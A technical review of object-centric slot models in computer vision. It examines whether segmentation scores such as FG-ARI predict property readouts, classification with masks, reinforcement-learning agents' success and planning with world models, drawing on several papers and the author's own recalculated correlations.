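Under cropping, FG-ARI often fell along with the readings, so a developer checking the masks would have noticed a problem. Occlusion and extra objects hardly lowered FG-ARI, although changes like these, which affect the whole scene, generally made the readings worse. SPACE handled scenes with extra objects remarkably well. Slot Attention sometimes failed on them, even with additional slots, although its FG-ARI fell little.

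The VAEs, which have no slots, often redrew the right number of objects in these larger scenes, with some mistakes in size, colour or shape. This surprised Dittadi and colleagues, because nothing in a VAE's design favours it. The VAEs' reconstruction error still rose more than the slot models' did. The property readings don't establish which kind of model is more robust, because those from the VAEs were often too close to the constant baseline to show a clear effect.

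The earlier rule of choosing the model with the highest FG-ARI therefore helps developers with images like the training images, but a stable FG-ARI on new images doesn't guarantee that the slots still describe the objects correctly. A sudden rise in reconstruction error could serve as a warning without requiring labels. It would probably miss some of MONet's failures, though, because MONet redraws changed images fairly well. Dittadi and colleagues suspect that MONet does this by dividing images into regions of similar colour, as it did on textured objects. These tests also cover only property prediction, and an agent that meets unseen objects or a planner under shift may depend on other properties.

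### Slot models on unfamiliar datasets

Dittadi and colleagues changed one feature of a synthetic scene at a time, but a real change of setting usually alters many at once. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025) studied this harder case in *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, testing slot models trained on COCO photographs on six other datasets with 18,874 images in total. These datasets range from synthetic scenes to photographs, and most contain object categories that COCO lacks.

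The three existing slot models in the comparison build their slots from the features of DINO, a pretrained image network. DINOSAUR learns by reconstructing these features instead of pixels, SPOT improves DINOSAUR's decoder, and SlotDiffusion uses a diffusion decoder. Didolkar and colleagues added FT-DINOSAUR, which also trains the encoder further on COCO. A frozen copy of the original encoder supplies the features to reconstruct, because training fails if those features change along with the encoder.

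| Model | FG-ARI on COCO (%) | Average FG-ARI on new datasets (%) | Average mBO on new datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 37.0 | 55.4 | 35.9 |
| SlotDiffusion | 37.3 | 65.8 | 41.2 |
| DINOSAUR | 42.4 | 68.4 | 32.7 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 48.5 | 71.2 | 42.9 |

Scores on the new datasets are higher than on COCO, probably because many of the new scenes are synthetic and easier to segment. A better comparison is with a model trained on the target dataset itself. FT-DINOSAUR trained on COCO scored nearly as well as such a model on most datasets and better on two, MOVi-C and YCB (images of household objects).

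DINOSAUR models trained on photographs also segmented synthetic scenes well, but models trained on synthetic scenes did poorly on photographs. Adding more photographs stopped helping after only about 8,000 for COCO and about 16,000 for the new datasets. So current slot models can still segment well after a large change of data, provided that they learned from realistic images.

Didolkar and colleagues also trained linear readouts on the slots. Readouts from the model trained on COCO predicted category about as well as those from DINOSAUR models trained on each target dataset (1% better in relative terms), and position somewhat less well (11% worse). Performance fell much less than in the earlier shift tests. The pretrained encoder is a likely reason, since DINO was trained on a large, varied set of photographs and few objects are entirely new to it.

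Among the three existing models, DINOSAUR gave the best property readings on average. It also had the highest average FG-ARI on the new datasets but the lowest mBO, which is an overlap score. This agrees with the finding on synthetic images that FG-ARI predicts property readings better than overlap scores do, although three models are too few to establish a correlation.

### Swapping the masks and keeping the encoder

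Slot models with different masks usually also differ in their encoders, decoders and training, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of the masks. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, avoided this problem by keeping the image encoder the same and changing only where the masks come from. They call their method OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks). It names the main object in a picture, and it needs no training of its own:

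1. A segmentation model divides the image into masks.
2. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside the mask grey, crops the image around the object and enlarges the result.
3. A pretrained encoder turns each of these pictures into a vector.
4. A selection rule picks the mask that seems to contain the main object.
5. OCCAM compares the vector for that mask with the vectors of phrases such as "A photo of" followed by a category name, and answers with the closest category.

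The encoders are versions of CLIP and SigLIP, two networks trained to match pictures with their captions. Such networks often rely on the background to recognize objects, because cows usually appear on grass and boats on water. This fails when an object appears in an unusual place, so removing the background should help.

The masks come from two models, FT-DINOSAUR and HQES, a segmentation model trained on human-made masks for about 151,000 images. HQES segments much better than FT-DINOSAUR. On MOVi-E, where each scene contains 11 to 23 objects, its FG-ARI is 87.2% against 71.1%, and its mBO is 63.8% against 29.9%. Didolkar and colleagues obtained the same MOVi-E scores for FT-DINOSAUR after training it on COCO alone, so neither model had trained on MOVi-E.

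Part of the difference in mBO comes from the number of masks, because HQES can produce as many as a scene needs while a slot model has a fixed number. Didolkar and colleagues found that this can matter a lot when they tested SAM, another segmentation model, trained on over a billion mask annotations. The largest version of SAM, with a variable number of masks, beat FT-DINOSAUR by an average of 30.7 mBO points on the new datasets. A smaller version with a fixed number of masks generally did worse than FT-DINOSAUR.

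HQES was trained on human-annotated masks, so the comparison tests the value of better segmentation but doesn't show how well an unsupervised model could learn to segment.

The hardest classification test is part of ImageNet-D, a set of generated images that show objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool. With SigLIP as the encoder, accuracy is 59.4% on the full images, 71.5% with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 78.5% with HQES's masks. With a large CLIP encoder, accuracy is 57.7% with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 68.0% with HQES's. The encoder is the same in each comparison, so HQES's gains of 7.0 and 10.3 points over FT-DINOSAUR come from the masks.

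All of these results with masks, however, depend on the true label, because the selection rule picks the mask for which the classifier gives the correct category the highest probability. Rubinstein and colleagues present this as a way to measure the quality of the object representations, not as a usable method, since nobody has the label in practice. Their comparison with LLaVA 1.5, a language model that accepts images and scored 73.3%, is uneven because LLaVA was not given the label.

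Using the true label to select a mask can inflate accuracy considerably. If a classifier guesses at random between two categories, independently for each of five masks, at least one guess will be right in $1 - (1/2)^5 \approx 97\%$ of images, and all of those images will be counted as correct. With many categories, correct guesses by chance are much rarer. The selection rule could also favour HQES because HQES may produce more masks to choose from than FT-DINOSAUR, which had only five slots in these experiments.

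Rubinstein and colleagues checked the rule on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and sea birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with true masks available. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest score, was 96.0% with HQES masks selected using the label and 96.7% with the true masks. In a sample of 100 images, the rule picked something other than the bird five times. The inflation therefore seems small for HQES on this dataset, but the study has no such check for FT-DINOSAUR's masks or for ImageNet-D.

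### Results without the true label

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a selection rule that doesn't need the label. It gives each masked picture to $M = 5$ versions of CLIP and calculates how uncertain they are on average:

$$U(m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{c} p^{c} \log p^{c}$$

Here $p_k$ lists the probabilities that version $k$ assigns to the categories for mask $m$, and $p^c$ is the probability of category $c$. The entropy $H$ is 0 when one category has all the probability, and highest when all categories are equally likely. The rule picks the mask with the lowest average entropy, on the assumption that the main object is easier to recognise than a piece of background.

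The next table gives the large CLIP encoder's results in per cent. ImageNet-9 places objects from nine broad categories on backgrounds from other categories. UrbanCars combines city and country cars with misleading backgrounds and a misleading second object, such as a cow. The scores for Waterbirds and UrbanCars are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Full image | FT-DINOSAUR masks, no label | HQES masks, no label | FT-DINOSAUR masks, with label | HQES masks, with label |
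|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 52.4 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 68.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 100.0 |

Without the label, HQES masks still give better results than FT-DINOSAUR masks on three of the four datasets and equal results on UrbanCars, so the advantage of better segmentation doesn't depend on the label. The benefit of using masks at all is less certain. On ImageNet-9, the full image gives better results than either set of masks, so choosing the wrong mask can hurt results more than removing the background helps.

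Choosing the right mask is a separate problem from drawing accurate ones, and the usual score for choosing masks is also a poor guide to usefulness. Rubinstein and colleagues compared selection rules on ordinary ImageNet photographs using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen main-object mask gets a better score than a randomly chosen other mask. The rule that uses the label scored almost the same as the entropy rule (90.1% versus 89.6%), but on ImageNet-D with HQES masks, using the label raises classification accuracy from 60.4% to 68.0%. This is probably because the classifier confidently mistakes the background for one of the categories much more often in images with misleading backgrounds than in ordinary photographs.

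The benefit of better masks also depends on how the encoder uses them. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, which receives the whole image and, as an extra input, a mask marking the region to focus on. The background remains visible, so an inaccurate mask does less damage. With the label, HQES's lead over FT-DINOSAUR on ImageNet-D falls from 10.3 points to 4.8, and the two are level on ImageNet-9. Without the label, FT-DINOSAUR's masks are slightly better on UrbanCars, at 92.0% against 91.2% for HQES.

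CounterAnimals provides a test with real photographs of animals in common settings, such as polar bears on snow, and uncommon ones, such as polar bears on dirt. The large CLIP encoder is 15.0 points less accurate on the uncommon settings. Applying the rule without the label reduces this gap to 13.1 points with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 8.8 with HQES's, so better masks remove more of it. Even with the label, a gap of 8.5 points remains, and Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the photographs in uncommon settings may simply be harder to recognise.

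These experiments don't show how much a given gain in FG-ARI or mBO would improve accuracy, because they compare only two sources of masks and the segmentation scores come from MOVi scenes instead of the images used for classification. FG-ARI would also be a poor score for the many images with a single foreground object, since a mask of the whole image would score perfectly while keeping all of the misleading background. FG-ARI was the better guide for property readings, but it doesn't penalize masks for including background, which is the mistake that harms classification.

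OCCAM also uses the masks from FT-DINOSAUR but discards its slot vectors. The results show that accurate masks help when a separate, strong encoder describes each region, but the experiments don't test whether a slot model with better masks also learns better slot vectors. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that segmentation models have largely achieved the original aim of isolating objects, and that researchers should move on to applications. Didolkar and colleagues point out that slot models still have one advantage over SAM, which is that they provide an explicit representation of each object.

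A more recent approach uses accurate masks to train the object representations themselves. According to *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026), models that learn both masks and representations from scratch on natural images find regions that don't match objects, which prevents them from learning object representations. The paper's model instead pools the features within each supplied mask into one vector per object and learns to give the same object similar vectors in different views of an image. It needs masks only during training.

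## Do agents learn better from better-segmented objects?

Agents that learn from slots do not reliably do better when the slot model produces better masks. *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared four slot models and found that FG-ARI correlated negatively with the agents' success on every task where it measured both. Four models are too few to show that better masks make agents worse. But on one task, two of the models had the same FG-ARI, and agents succeeded in 79% of episodes with one and 5% with the other.

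In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (here an image) and chooses an action, and some actions bring a reward. The agent's policy is the network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return,

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Yoon and colleagues trained all their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This standard algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected, and limits how far the policy can change in a single update.

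Learning is harder for an agent than for a readout, which is given the right answer for every object in its training images. An agent in this study receives only a single reward at the end of a successful episode, so it has to learn which objects matter from much less information.

In four of the five tasks, the agent is a red circle that moves up, down, left or right among flat coloured shapes:

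- In Object Goal, it has to reach a blue square without first touching any of three other objects.
- In Object Interaction, it has to push a blue square to a marked area, past two other squares. It can't push two objects at once.
- In Object Comparison, it has to reach the only one of four objects that has no duplicate, such as a green square among three blue triangles.
- In Property Comparison, it has to reach the object whose colour or shape no other object shares.

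Yoon and colleagues trained each slot model on a million images of five randomly placed objects, then froze the encoder and trained agents on its slots for 2 million steps. They averaged the results over three random seeds. The slot models are SLATE, Slot Attention, a larger Slot Attention that matches SLATE in size, and IODINE, an older model that starts with a guess for each slot and corrects it over several rounds.

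### Slots help agents that have to compare objects

The next table compares SLATE with inputs that don't divide the image by object. Each number is the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded. Agents in the first row receive a list of every object's true colour, shape, size and position. A CNN is an ordinary image network, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) is an image network that learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture.

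| Input to the agent | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Comparison | Property Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object states | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SLATE slots | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Features of SLATE's image network, without slots | 0.905 | 0.409 | 0.249 | 0.230 |
| One vector from a CNN trained with the agent | 0.987 | 0.784 | 0.225 | 0.232 |
| Grid of features from a CNN trained with the agent | 0.976 | 0.291 | 0.192 | 0.189 |
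| Patch features from a pretrained MAE | 0.901 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.219 |
| One vector from a pretrained VAE | 0.674 | 0.340 | 0.386 | 0.387 |

On the two comparison tasks, SLATE's slots work as well as the true states, while the CNN succeeds about as often as an agent that touches one of the four objects at random. The features of SLATE's own image network fail when they aren't grouped into slots, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the advantage. Dividing the image into patches doesn't help either. The MAE's patches are 16 pixels wide and the objects about 10, so one patch may contain parts of two objects, and one object may span several patches.

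On Object Goal and Object Interaction, a CNN trained together with the agent does as well as SLATE. So a task can involve several objects and still not require slots. Yoon and colleagues conclude that slots mainly help when the agent has to reason about relations between objects. (No agent could reach 1.0 on Object Interaction, because the other squares sometimes block every path.)

The number of objects matters too. When Object Goal had six objects instead of four, the CNN's success rate fell from 0.985 to 0.746, while SLATE's fell only from 0.979 to 0.950. When the blue square was the only object, even the VAE did as well as SLATE. These results suggest that a single vector becomes harder to use as it represents more objects.

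Agents that used slots also learned the comparison tasks in fewer steps and less computing time. On Object Interaction, SLATE needed more steps than the CNN, and it took far more time because computing slots is slow.

### Higher FG-ARI, lower success

These comparisons show that separate slots can help an agent, but not whether more accurate masks help further. To test that, Yoon and colleagues computed FG-ARI for each of the four slot models on images that a random policy collected in each task. Each cell in the table below gives FG-ARI first, then the agent's success rate. We calculated the Pearson correlations in the last two rows from these published scores.

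| Slot model | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Comparison | Property Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLATE | 0.910 / 0.985 | 0.919 / 0.787 | 0.912 / 0.979 | 0.911 / 0.980 |
| Slot Attention | 0.928 / 0.983 | 0.936 / 0.000 | 0.929 / 0.975 | 0.930 / 0.947 |
| Slot Attention, larger | 0.913 / 0.986 | 0.919 / 0.047 | 0.914 / 0.967 | 0.916 / 0.970 |
| IODINE | 0.918 / 0.916 | 0.926 / 0.003 | 0.920 / 0.698 | 0.922 / 0.624 |
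| Correlation, all four models | −0.10 | −0.54 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Correlation without IODINE | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.08 | −1.00 |

Slot Attention has the highest FG-ARI on every task, but its agent never succeeds on Object Interaction. SLATE's agent is the best or within 0.001 of the best on every task, even though SLATE has the lowest FG-ARI (tied with the larger Slot Attention on Object Interaction).

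The signs agree with those Yoon and colleagues report, but three of the four correlations are weak, and all of them depend heavily on single models. On Object Comparison, the correlation is negative only because IODINE has a middling FG-ARI and by far the lowest success rate. Without IODINE, it is slightly positive. The three success rates behind the strong correlation on Object Goal (−0.88) differ by only 0.003. On Object Interaction, most of the correlation comes from SLATE, because the other three agents all fail.

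The models' masks also hardly differ. The gap in FG-ARI between the best and worst models is less than 0.02 on every task, which is equivalent to less than one misplaced pixel per object. For example, if each of five 90-pixel objects loses three pixels to another object's slot, FG-ARI is about 0.92, and losing a fourth pixel from each would lower it to 0.89.

Yoon and colleagues kept the scenes simple so that poor segmentation would not distort their comparison of slots with other inputs. This makes the study a poor test of whether mask quality matters, and they suggest that the correlation weakens once segmentation is good enough. A better test would vary mask quality widely within one architecture, as Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues did for planning in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026).

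Still, the result is a reason not to choose between good slot models by FG-ARI. Anyone who did so would have picked Slot Attention for all four tasks. On three of them this would have hurt performance only a little, but on Object Interaction the agent would have learned nothing useful.

### Accurate readings don't guarantee a good agent

Yoon and colleagues also trained readouts on the same slots, so we can use their results to test Dittadi's assumption that properties a readout can easily retrieve are also usable in other tasks. Across the four models, readout accuracy correlated positively with the agents' success on some tasks and negatively on others. The same was true of reconstruction error.

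On Object Interaction, readouts from SLATE and the larger Slot Attention were about equally good. The $R^2$ for position was 0.875 with SLATE and 0.899 with the larger Slot Attention. Accuracy was 99.1% and 98.8% for colour, and 99.7% and 97.7% for shape. But the agent using SLATE had a success rate of 0.787, compared with 0.047 for the agent using the larger Slot Attention.

IODINE is another counterexample. On the comparison tasks, its readouts were nearly perfect (at least 0.992 for position and 99.7% for colour and shape), but its agents succeeded in less than 70% of episodes. A readout trained on labelled examples could evidently extract everything the agent needed to know about each object from the slots, but the slots were still a worse starting point for an agent that had to learn from occasional rewards.

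Inaccurate readouts of a property can hurt an agent that needs that property. On Object Goal, the agent needs colour to identify the blue square. IODINE's readouts got colour right only 65.8% of the time, and its agent had the lowest success rate of the four slot models. Slot Attention's readouts of position were poor on the same task, with an $R^2$ of 0.512, but its agent still succeeded in 98.3% of episodes. Yoon and colleagues point out that the agent only has to get near the target, so it doesn't need the exact position.

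### The pooling layer can decide the outcome

An agent's policy needs a single vector, so a pooling layer combines the agent's slots into one. To pool slots, Yoon and colleagues mainly used a transformer, in which each slot repeatedly gathers information from the others, weighted by what the slots contain. They also tried three alternatives.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network, takes all the slots joined into one list. The slots have no fixed order, so the blue square may be in the first part of the list for one image and the fourth for the next, and the MLP has to learn to recognise it in every position.

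Deep Sets and relation networks avoid this problem by adding up the outputs of a shared network:

$$z_{\text{Deep Sets}} = f\Big(\sum_{k} g(s_k)\Big), \qquad z_{\text{relation}} = f\Big(\sum_{j,k} h(s_j, s_k)\Big)$$

Here $s_k$ is slot $k$, and $f$, $g$ and $h$ are small networks trained together with the policy. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the order of the slots no longer matters. Deep Sets processes each slot separately before summing, while a relation network processes the slots in pairs.

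| Task and input | Transformer | Deep Sets | Relation network | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Interaction, true states | 0.027 | 0.697 | 0.317 | 0.795 |
| Object Interaction, SLATE | 0.787 | 0.103 | 0.093 | 0.030 |
| Object Interaction, larger Slot Attention | 0.047 | 0.273 | 0.087 | not tested |
| Property Comparison, true states | 0.968 | 0.880 | 0.870 | not reported |
| Property Comparison, SLATE | 0.980 | 0.513 | 0.150 | 0.229 |
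| Property Comparison, larger Slot Attention | 0.970 | 0.650 | 0.410 | not tested |

On Object Interaction, an agent that receives the true states almost always fails when its pooling layer is a transformer, even though its input is complete. With an MLP, it does as well as any agent in the study. SLATE's success rate instead drops from 0.787 with a transformer to 0.030 with an MLP. A low success rate on this task is therefore weak evidence that a representation is bad, because the same representation might do well with another pooling layer.

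The choice of pooling layer can also change which slot model produces the better agent. On Property Comparison, the larger Slot Attention has a slightly higher FG-ARI than SLATE (0.916 against 0.911). SLATE's agent is slightly better with a transformer as the pooling layer, but the larger Slot Attention's is clearly better with Deep Sets or a relation network. So for this pair, whether the model with the higher FG-ARI also produces the better agent depends on the pooling layer, which plays no part in segmentation.

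Yoon and colleagues suggest that SLATE suits transformer pooling because its decoder is also a transformer, whereas Slot Attention and IODINE make a picture for each slot and blend the pictures. The table partly supports this, since SLATE loses more than the larger Slot Attention when another layer replaces the transformer. But this can't be the full explanation, because a transformer also works well with Slot Attention on both comparison tasks. Deep Sets and relation networks might also have done better with more tuning, since Yoon and colleagues took the settings for these layers from earlier papers.

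The pooling layer matters much less on Object Goal, where SLATE still reaches 0.900 with an MLP. The agent only has to find one familiar object there, so the relations between slots are less important.

### Imperfect masks on a robotic task

The fifth task, Object Reaching, has more realistic images, and SLATE segments them less well. A simulated robot with three fingers has to touch a blue cube with its one movable finger before touching any other cube. The agent sees only the image, with no measurements of the finger's position.

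SLATE's masks sometimes divided objects between slots and didn't capture the finger accurately. The agent using SLATE still learned faster and reached a higher success rate than the agents using a CNN or a VAE. Yoon and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of an agent given the true states.

An agent can therefore perform well even when its masks are visibly imperfect. However, SLATE was the only slot model tested on this task, and its masks were judged from example images rather than a segmentation score. A slot model with better masks might have produced an even better agent.

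### Unfamiliar colours, shapes and numbers of objects

Yoon and colleagues also tested the trained agents on scenes that differed from those in training. Adding objects had little effect. For example, SLATE's success rate fell from 0.950 to 0.923 when the number of objects in Object Comparison rose from four to six. Changing the colours of the other objects in Object Goal and Object Interaction also had little effect, because the blue square stayed the same.

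New colours and shapes hurt performance much more on the comparison tasks, where any object could be the target. The next table gives success rates on Object Comparison when both familiar colours, or both familiar shapes, are replaced by new ones.

| Input to the agent | Familiar objects | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object states | 0.933 | 0.183 | 0.213 |
| SLATE | 0.950 | 0.647 | 0.447 |
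| Slot Attention | 0.937 | 0.377 | 0.573 |
| Slot Attention, larger | 0.930 | 0.650 | 0.573 |
| IODINE | 0.700 | 0.280 | 0.503 |

Agents with the true states did worst, probably because those states represent each colour and shape by an arbitrary number. If blue is 0 and green is 1, an agent that has seen only those two numbers can't know what to do with a 5. Slots are computed from the picture, so the slots of two identical pink squares may resemble each other even if the agent has never seen pink.

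FG-ARI on the familiar scenes doesn't consistently predict which slot model performs best with new colours or shapes. Across the four models, we calculate that its correlation with success is −0.75 for new colours and +0.55 for new shapes. On Property Comparison, the correlations are −0.83 and +0.52.

Two further experiments with SLATE tested whether pretraining the encoder on the new colours or shapes would help the agent. When the colours were new to the agent but not to the encoder, the success rate on Property Comparison was 0.567, about the same as when they were new to both (0.590). The encoder's unfamiliarity with the colours therefore can't explain most of the fall from 0.927. Pretraining on the new shapes may have helped (0.663 against 0.527), but the results varied a lot between runs.

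In the second experiment, the colours and shapes were new to the encoder, but the agent trained on them from the start. The agent reached 0.963 on Object Comparison and 0.900 on Property Comparison. SLATE separated the new objects accurately, although it couldn't redraw them perfectly.

Dittadi and colleagues, by contrast, found that retraining a readout on changed images recovered little of the lost accuracy. The results may differ because a readout has to predict an object's exact properties, while an agent on a comparison task only has to tell whether two slots are alike. Slots that represent a new object wrongly can still be good enough for that if they represent identical objects in the same way.

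### Agents that use a pretrained segmentation model

More recent work on robots has often compared slots with scene-centric inputs. In *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024), replacing a conventional image encoder with slots raised average success on four odd-one-out tasks from 6.9% to 74.6%. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026), a robot trained to pick up a cube succeeded in 55.0% of attempts with slots and 32.6% with a single vector. A grid of patches did no better than the single vector. These results agree with those of Yoon and colleagues on the value of slots. But each comparison uses one slot model, so it can't show whether better masks would produce better agents.

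*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question. Its agent, OC-STORM, plays video games and gets its object vectors from a pretrained segmentation model instead of unsupervised slots. A person marks the important objects in a few frames, typically 6 to 12, and the segmentation model follows them through the game. OC-STORM also receives a small version of the whole image. It learns to predict how the game will continue and trains its policy on these predictions.

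Zhang and colleagues tested two segmentation models, Cutie and SAM2, on 26 Atari games with five seeds each. They scored each agent on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. STORM is the same agent without object information.

| Object information | Mean score (%) | Median score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (STORM) | 114.2 | 42.5 |
| Cutie's masks | 107.2 | 35.5 |
| SAM2's object vectors | 124.6 | 35.0 |
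| Cutie's object vectors | 134.8 | 43.8 |

SAM2 does better than Cutie on video segmentation benchmarks, but agents do better on average with Cutie's vectors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the two models build their vectors. Cutie combines the image features within the object's mask, while SAM2 produces a vector meant for classifying pixels, which may lose information about position and context. In a separate test on the game Boxing, a decoder learned to redraw the scene from either model's vectors, but took longer with SAM2's. The information therefore seems to be present in both but easier to extract from Cutie's.

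Cutie's vectors score higher on 15 games and SAM2's on 10, with one tie. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure mask quality on the games themselves, so SAM2 may not be the better segmenter there.

The two Cutie rows allow a cleaner comparison of masks and vectors, because both agents use the same segmentation model. The agent given masks had a lower mean score than the agent given no object information, and the agent given vectors had the highest. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to resolution. The masks must fit into a 64-by-64-pixel image, where small objects lose detail, whereas Cutie computes its vectors from the full-sized image.

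Segmentation does matter when it misses objects entirely. Zhang and colleagues divided the games by whether the segmentation models could consistently find every object that matters for playing. In the 13 games where they could, Cutie's vectors raised the mean score from 147.7% to 186.2%. In the other 13, the score rose only from 80.8% to 83.4%. But the groups also differ in other ways. For example, some games in the second group contain mazes or walls, which one vector per object can't represent well.

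An experiment on Boxing and Pong avoids this problem by varying detection quality within each game. Zhang and colleagues removed the image from the agent's input and randomly replaced object vectors with zeros, which the agent also receives when the segmentation model finds nothing. The fewer vectors they replaced, the higher the agents' returns. This shows that agents perform worse when objects are missing, but a zeroed vector is a much cruder error than an inaccurate outline. Repeating the experiment with masks that merge neighbouring objects or cut off their edges would show how accurate the outlines need to be.

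## Does planning improve as slots improve?

On a simple pushing task, planning improves considerably as the slots improve, then levels off once the slots separate the objects well. Nazirjonov and colleagues showed this in an August 2026 preprint by training world models on successive versions of a single slot encoder. Planning success and FG-ARI had a Pearson correlation of 0.96, whereas the correlations among the reinforcement learning agents were negative. Comparing versions of one encoder is better controlled than comparing four different slot models. But the versions differ in more than their masks, so we can't conclude from the correlation alone that better masks caused the better planning.

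### How a planner uses slots

A planner compares possible actions before taking any of them. To do this, it uses a world model, a network that predicts how a representation of the scene will change after an action. Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, the planner needs no rewards. Recordings of past actions and their results are enough to train the world model, and an image of the desired scene serves as the goal.

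Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, planned this way with a grid of image features. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, adapted the method to slots, and Nazirjonov and colleagues built on their version:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into slots.
2. The planner draws 300 random sequences of actions, each covering 25 time steps.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts what the slots will be at the end.
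4. The planner measures how far the predicted slots are from the goal slots.
5. It keeps the 30 sequences with the smallest distance and draws 300 new ones that resemble them.

Drawing, scoring and redrawing sequences in this way is called the cross-entropy method. If most of the 30 best sequences push a block to the right, most of the next 300 will too. After 30 rounds, the planner carries out the average of the sequences it has converged on.

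The distance in step 4 is the planner's cost:

$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \hat{z}_k - z_k^{\text{goal}} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of slots, $\hat{z}_k$ is the predicted vector of slot $k$, and $z_k^{\text{goal}}$ is the vector of slot $k$ in the goal image. All slots count equally, whether they describe the block or the background.

This formula only works if slot $k$ describes the same object in both images. If slot 1 holds the block now but slot 2 holds it in the goal image, even a plan that puts every object in the right place will score poorly. Nazirjonov and colleagues mainly used SlotContrast, an encoder with a training term that keeps each object in the same slot from frame to frame. C-JEPA (Nam and colleagues' model) uses VideoSAUR, which doesn't guarantee this, so its planner first uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the closest overall pairing of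 predicted slots with goal slots.

### Many versions of one encoder

In PushT, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block across a flat surface. An attempt succeeds if the combined position error of the pusher and block is within 20 pixels and the block's angle is within 20 degrees of the goal. A policy that acts at random succeeds 2% of the time.

Nazirjonov and colleagues saved copies of SlotContrast, called checkpoints, at intermediate points of its training. The checkpoints ranged from poor to good at separating objects. For each one, they trained a new world model of the same design on its slots and tested it with the same planner. Planning success correlated at 0.96 with FG-ARI and at 0.94 with mBO, and rose little further once both scores had levelled off.

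So the result is mainly a reason to avoid encoders that fail to separate the objects. Developers usually have to choose between fully trained encoders, and the scores were little help in that range.

The paper's text doesn't state how many checkpoints the correlations are based on. We calculate that a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.96 would run from about 0.51 to nearly 1 with five independent checkpoints, and from about 0.84 to 0.99 with ten. Checkpoints from the same training run aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

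### What else changes between checkpoints

Almost everything about an encoder improves together during training. The number of training steps might therefore correlate with planning success about as strongly as FG-ARI does, even though the step count doesn't itself improve plans. At least two changes other than better segmentation could explain the result.

Part of the correlation may come from slots keeping a stable order over time, which an ordinary segmentation score for single images doesn't measure. Nazirjonov and colleagues used the video versions of FG-ARI and mBO, which treat a whole clip as one large image and therefore require an object to stay in the same slot. Suppose a model separates two equally large objects perfectly in every frame but swaps their slots halfway through the clip. Its FG-ARI is 1 in each frame but about 0 over the clip. The planner's cost function also penalizes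 the swap. Repeating the sweep with the Hungarian algorithm matching slots in the cost function would help separate the effect of slot order from that of segmentation quality, because swapping slots would no longer raise the cost.

The other is the content of the slot vectors. As in Slot Attention, a slot with an accurate mask must contain the object's outline. In PushT, the block's outline shows its position and angle, which is exactly the information the planner needs about it, so better masks almost certainly come with more useful vectors. The link could be weaker in a task that depends on something a mask doesn't show, such as an object's weight or material.

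An experiment could address both problems by training several encoders for the same number of steps, with different settings to vary their masks. Reading out the block's position and angle at each checkpoint would also help. If planning success followed the accuracy of these readouts more closely than it followed FG-ARI, the content of the slots would be a better explanation than mask quality.

VideoSAUR is a useful check because it was trained differently. Its slots split the objects in PushT and mix them with the background, but the planner succeeds in 74.7% of attempts, compared with 84.7% for fully trained SlotContrast in the same setup. Planning can therefore work fairly well without clearly separated objects. The 10-point difference may not come entirely from the masks, because SlotContrast also uses newer image features (DINOv3 instead of DINOv2) and doesn't need slot matching.

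### A small cube and a large robot arm

The second task, OGBench-Cube, gave a much weaker result. A simulated robot arm has to bring a cube to within 4 cm of its goal position. Segmentation scores were already high at the first checkpoints, and planning success levelled off early.

Nazirjonov and colleagues explain this by the size of the objects. The arm is large and easy to segment, so it dominates FG-ARI and mBO, while the small cube that decides the task contributes little. We can test this explanation on a made-up scene in which the arm covers 1,900 pixels and the cube 100:

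| Mistake | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is cut into two halves | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| The cube is cut into two halves | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| The cube shares a slot with the arm | 0 | 0.50 |
| The cube shares a slot with a very large background | 1 | about 0.50 |

For FG-ARI, the explanation holds for some segmentation mistakes but not others. Splitting the cube in half barely changes the score, and merging it with the background doesn't change the score, although a planner would struggle to find the cube there. But FG-ARI falls to zero if the cube shares a slot with the arm. The explanation fits mBO less well because mBO weights all objects equally, regardless of size. The arm could still dominate the mBO score if the true masks divided the robot into several parts.

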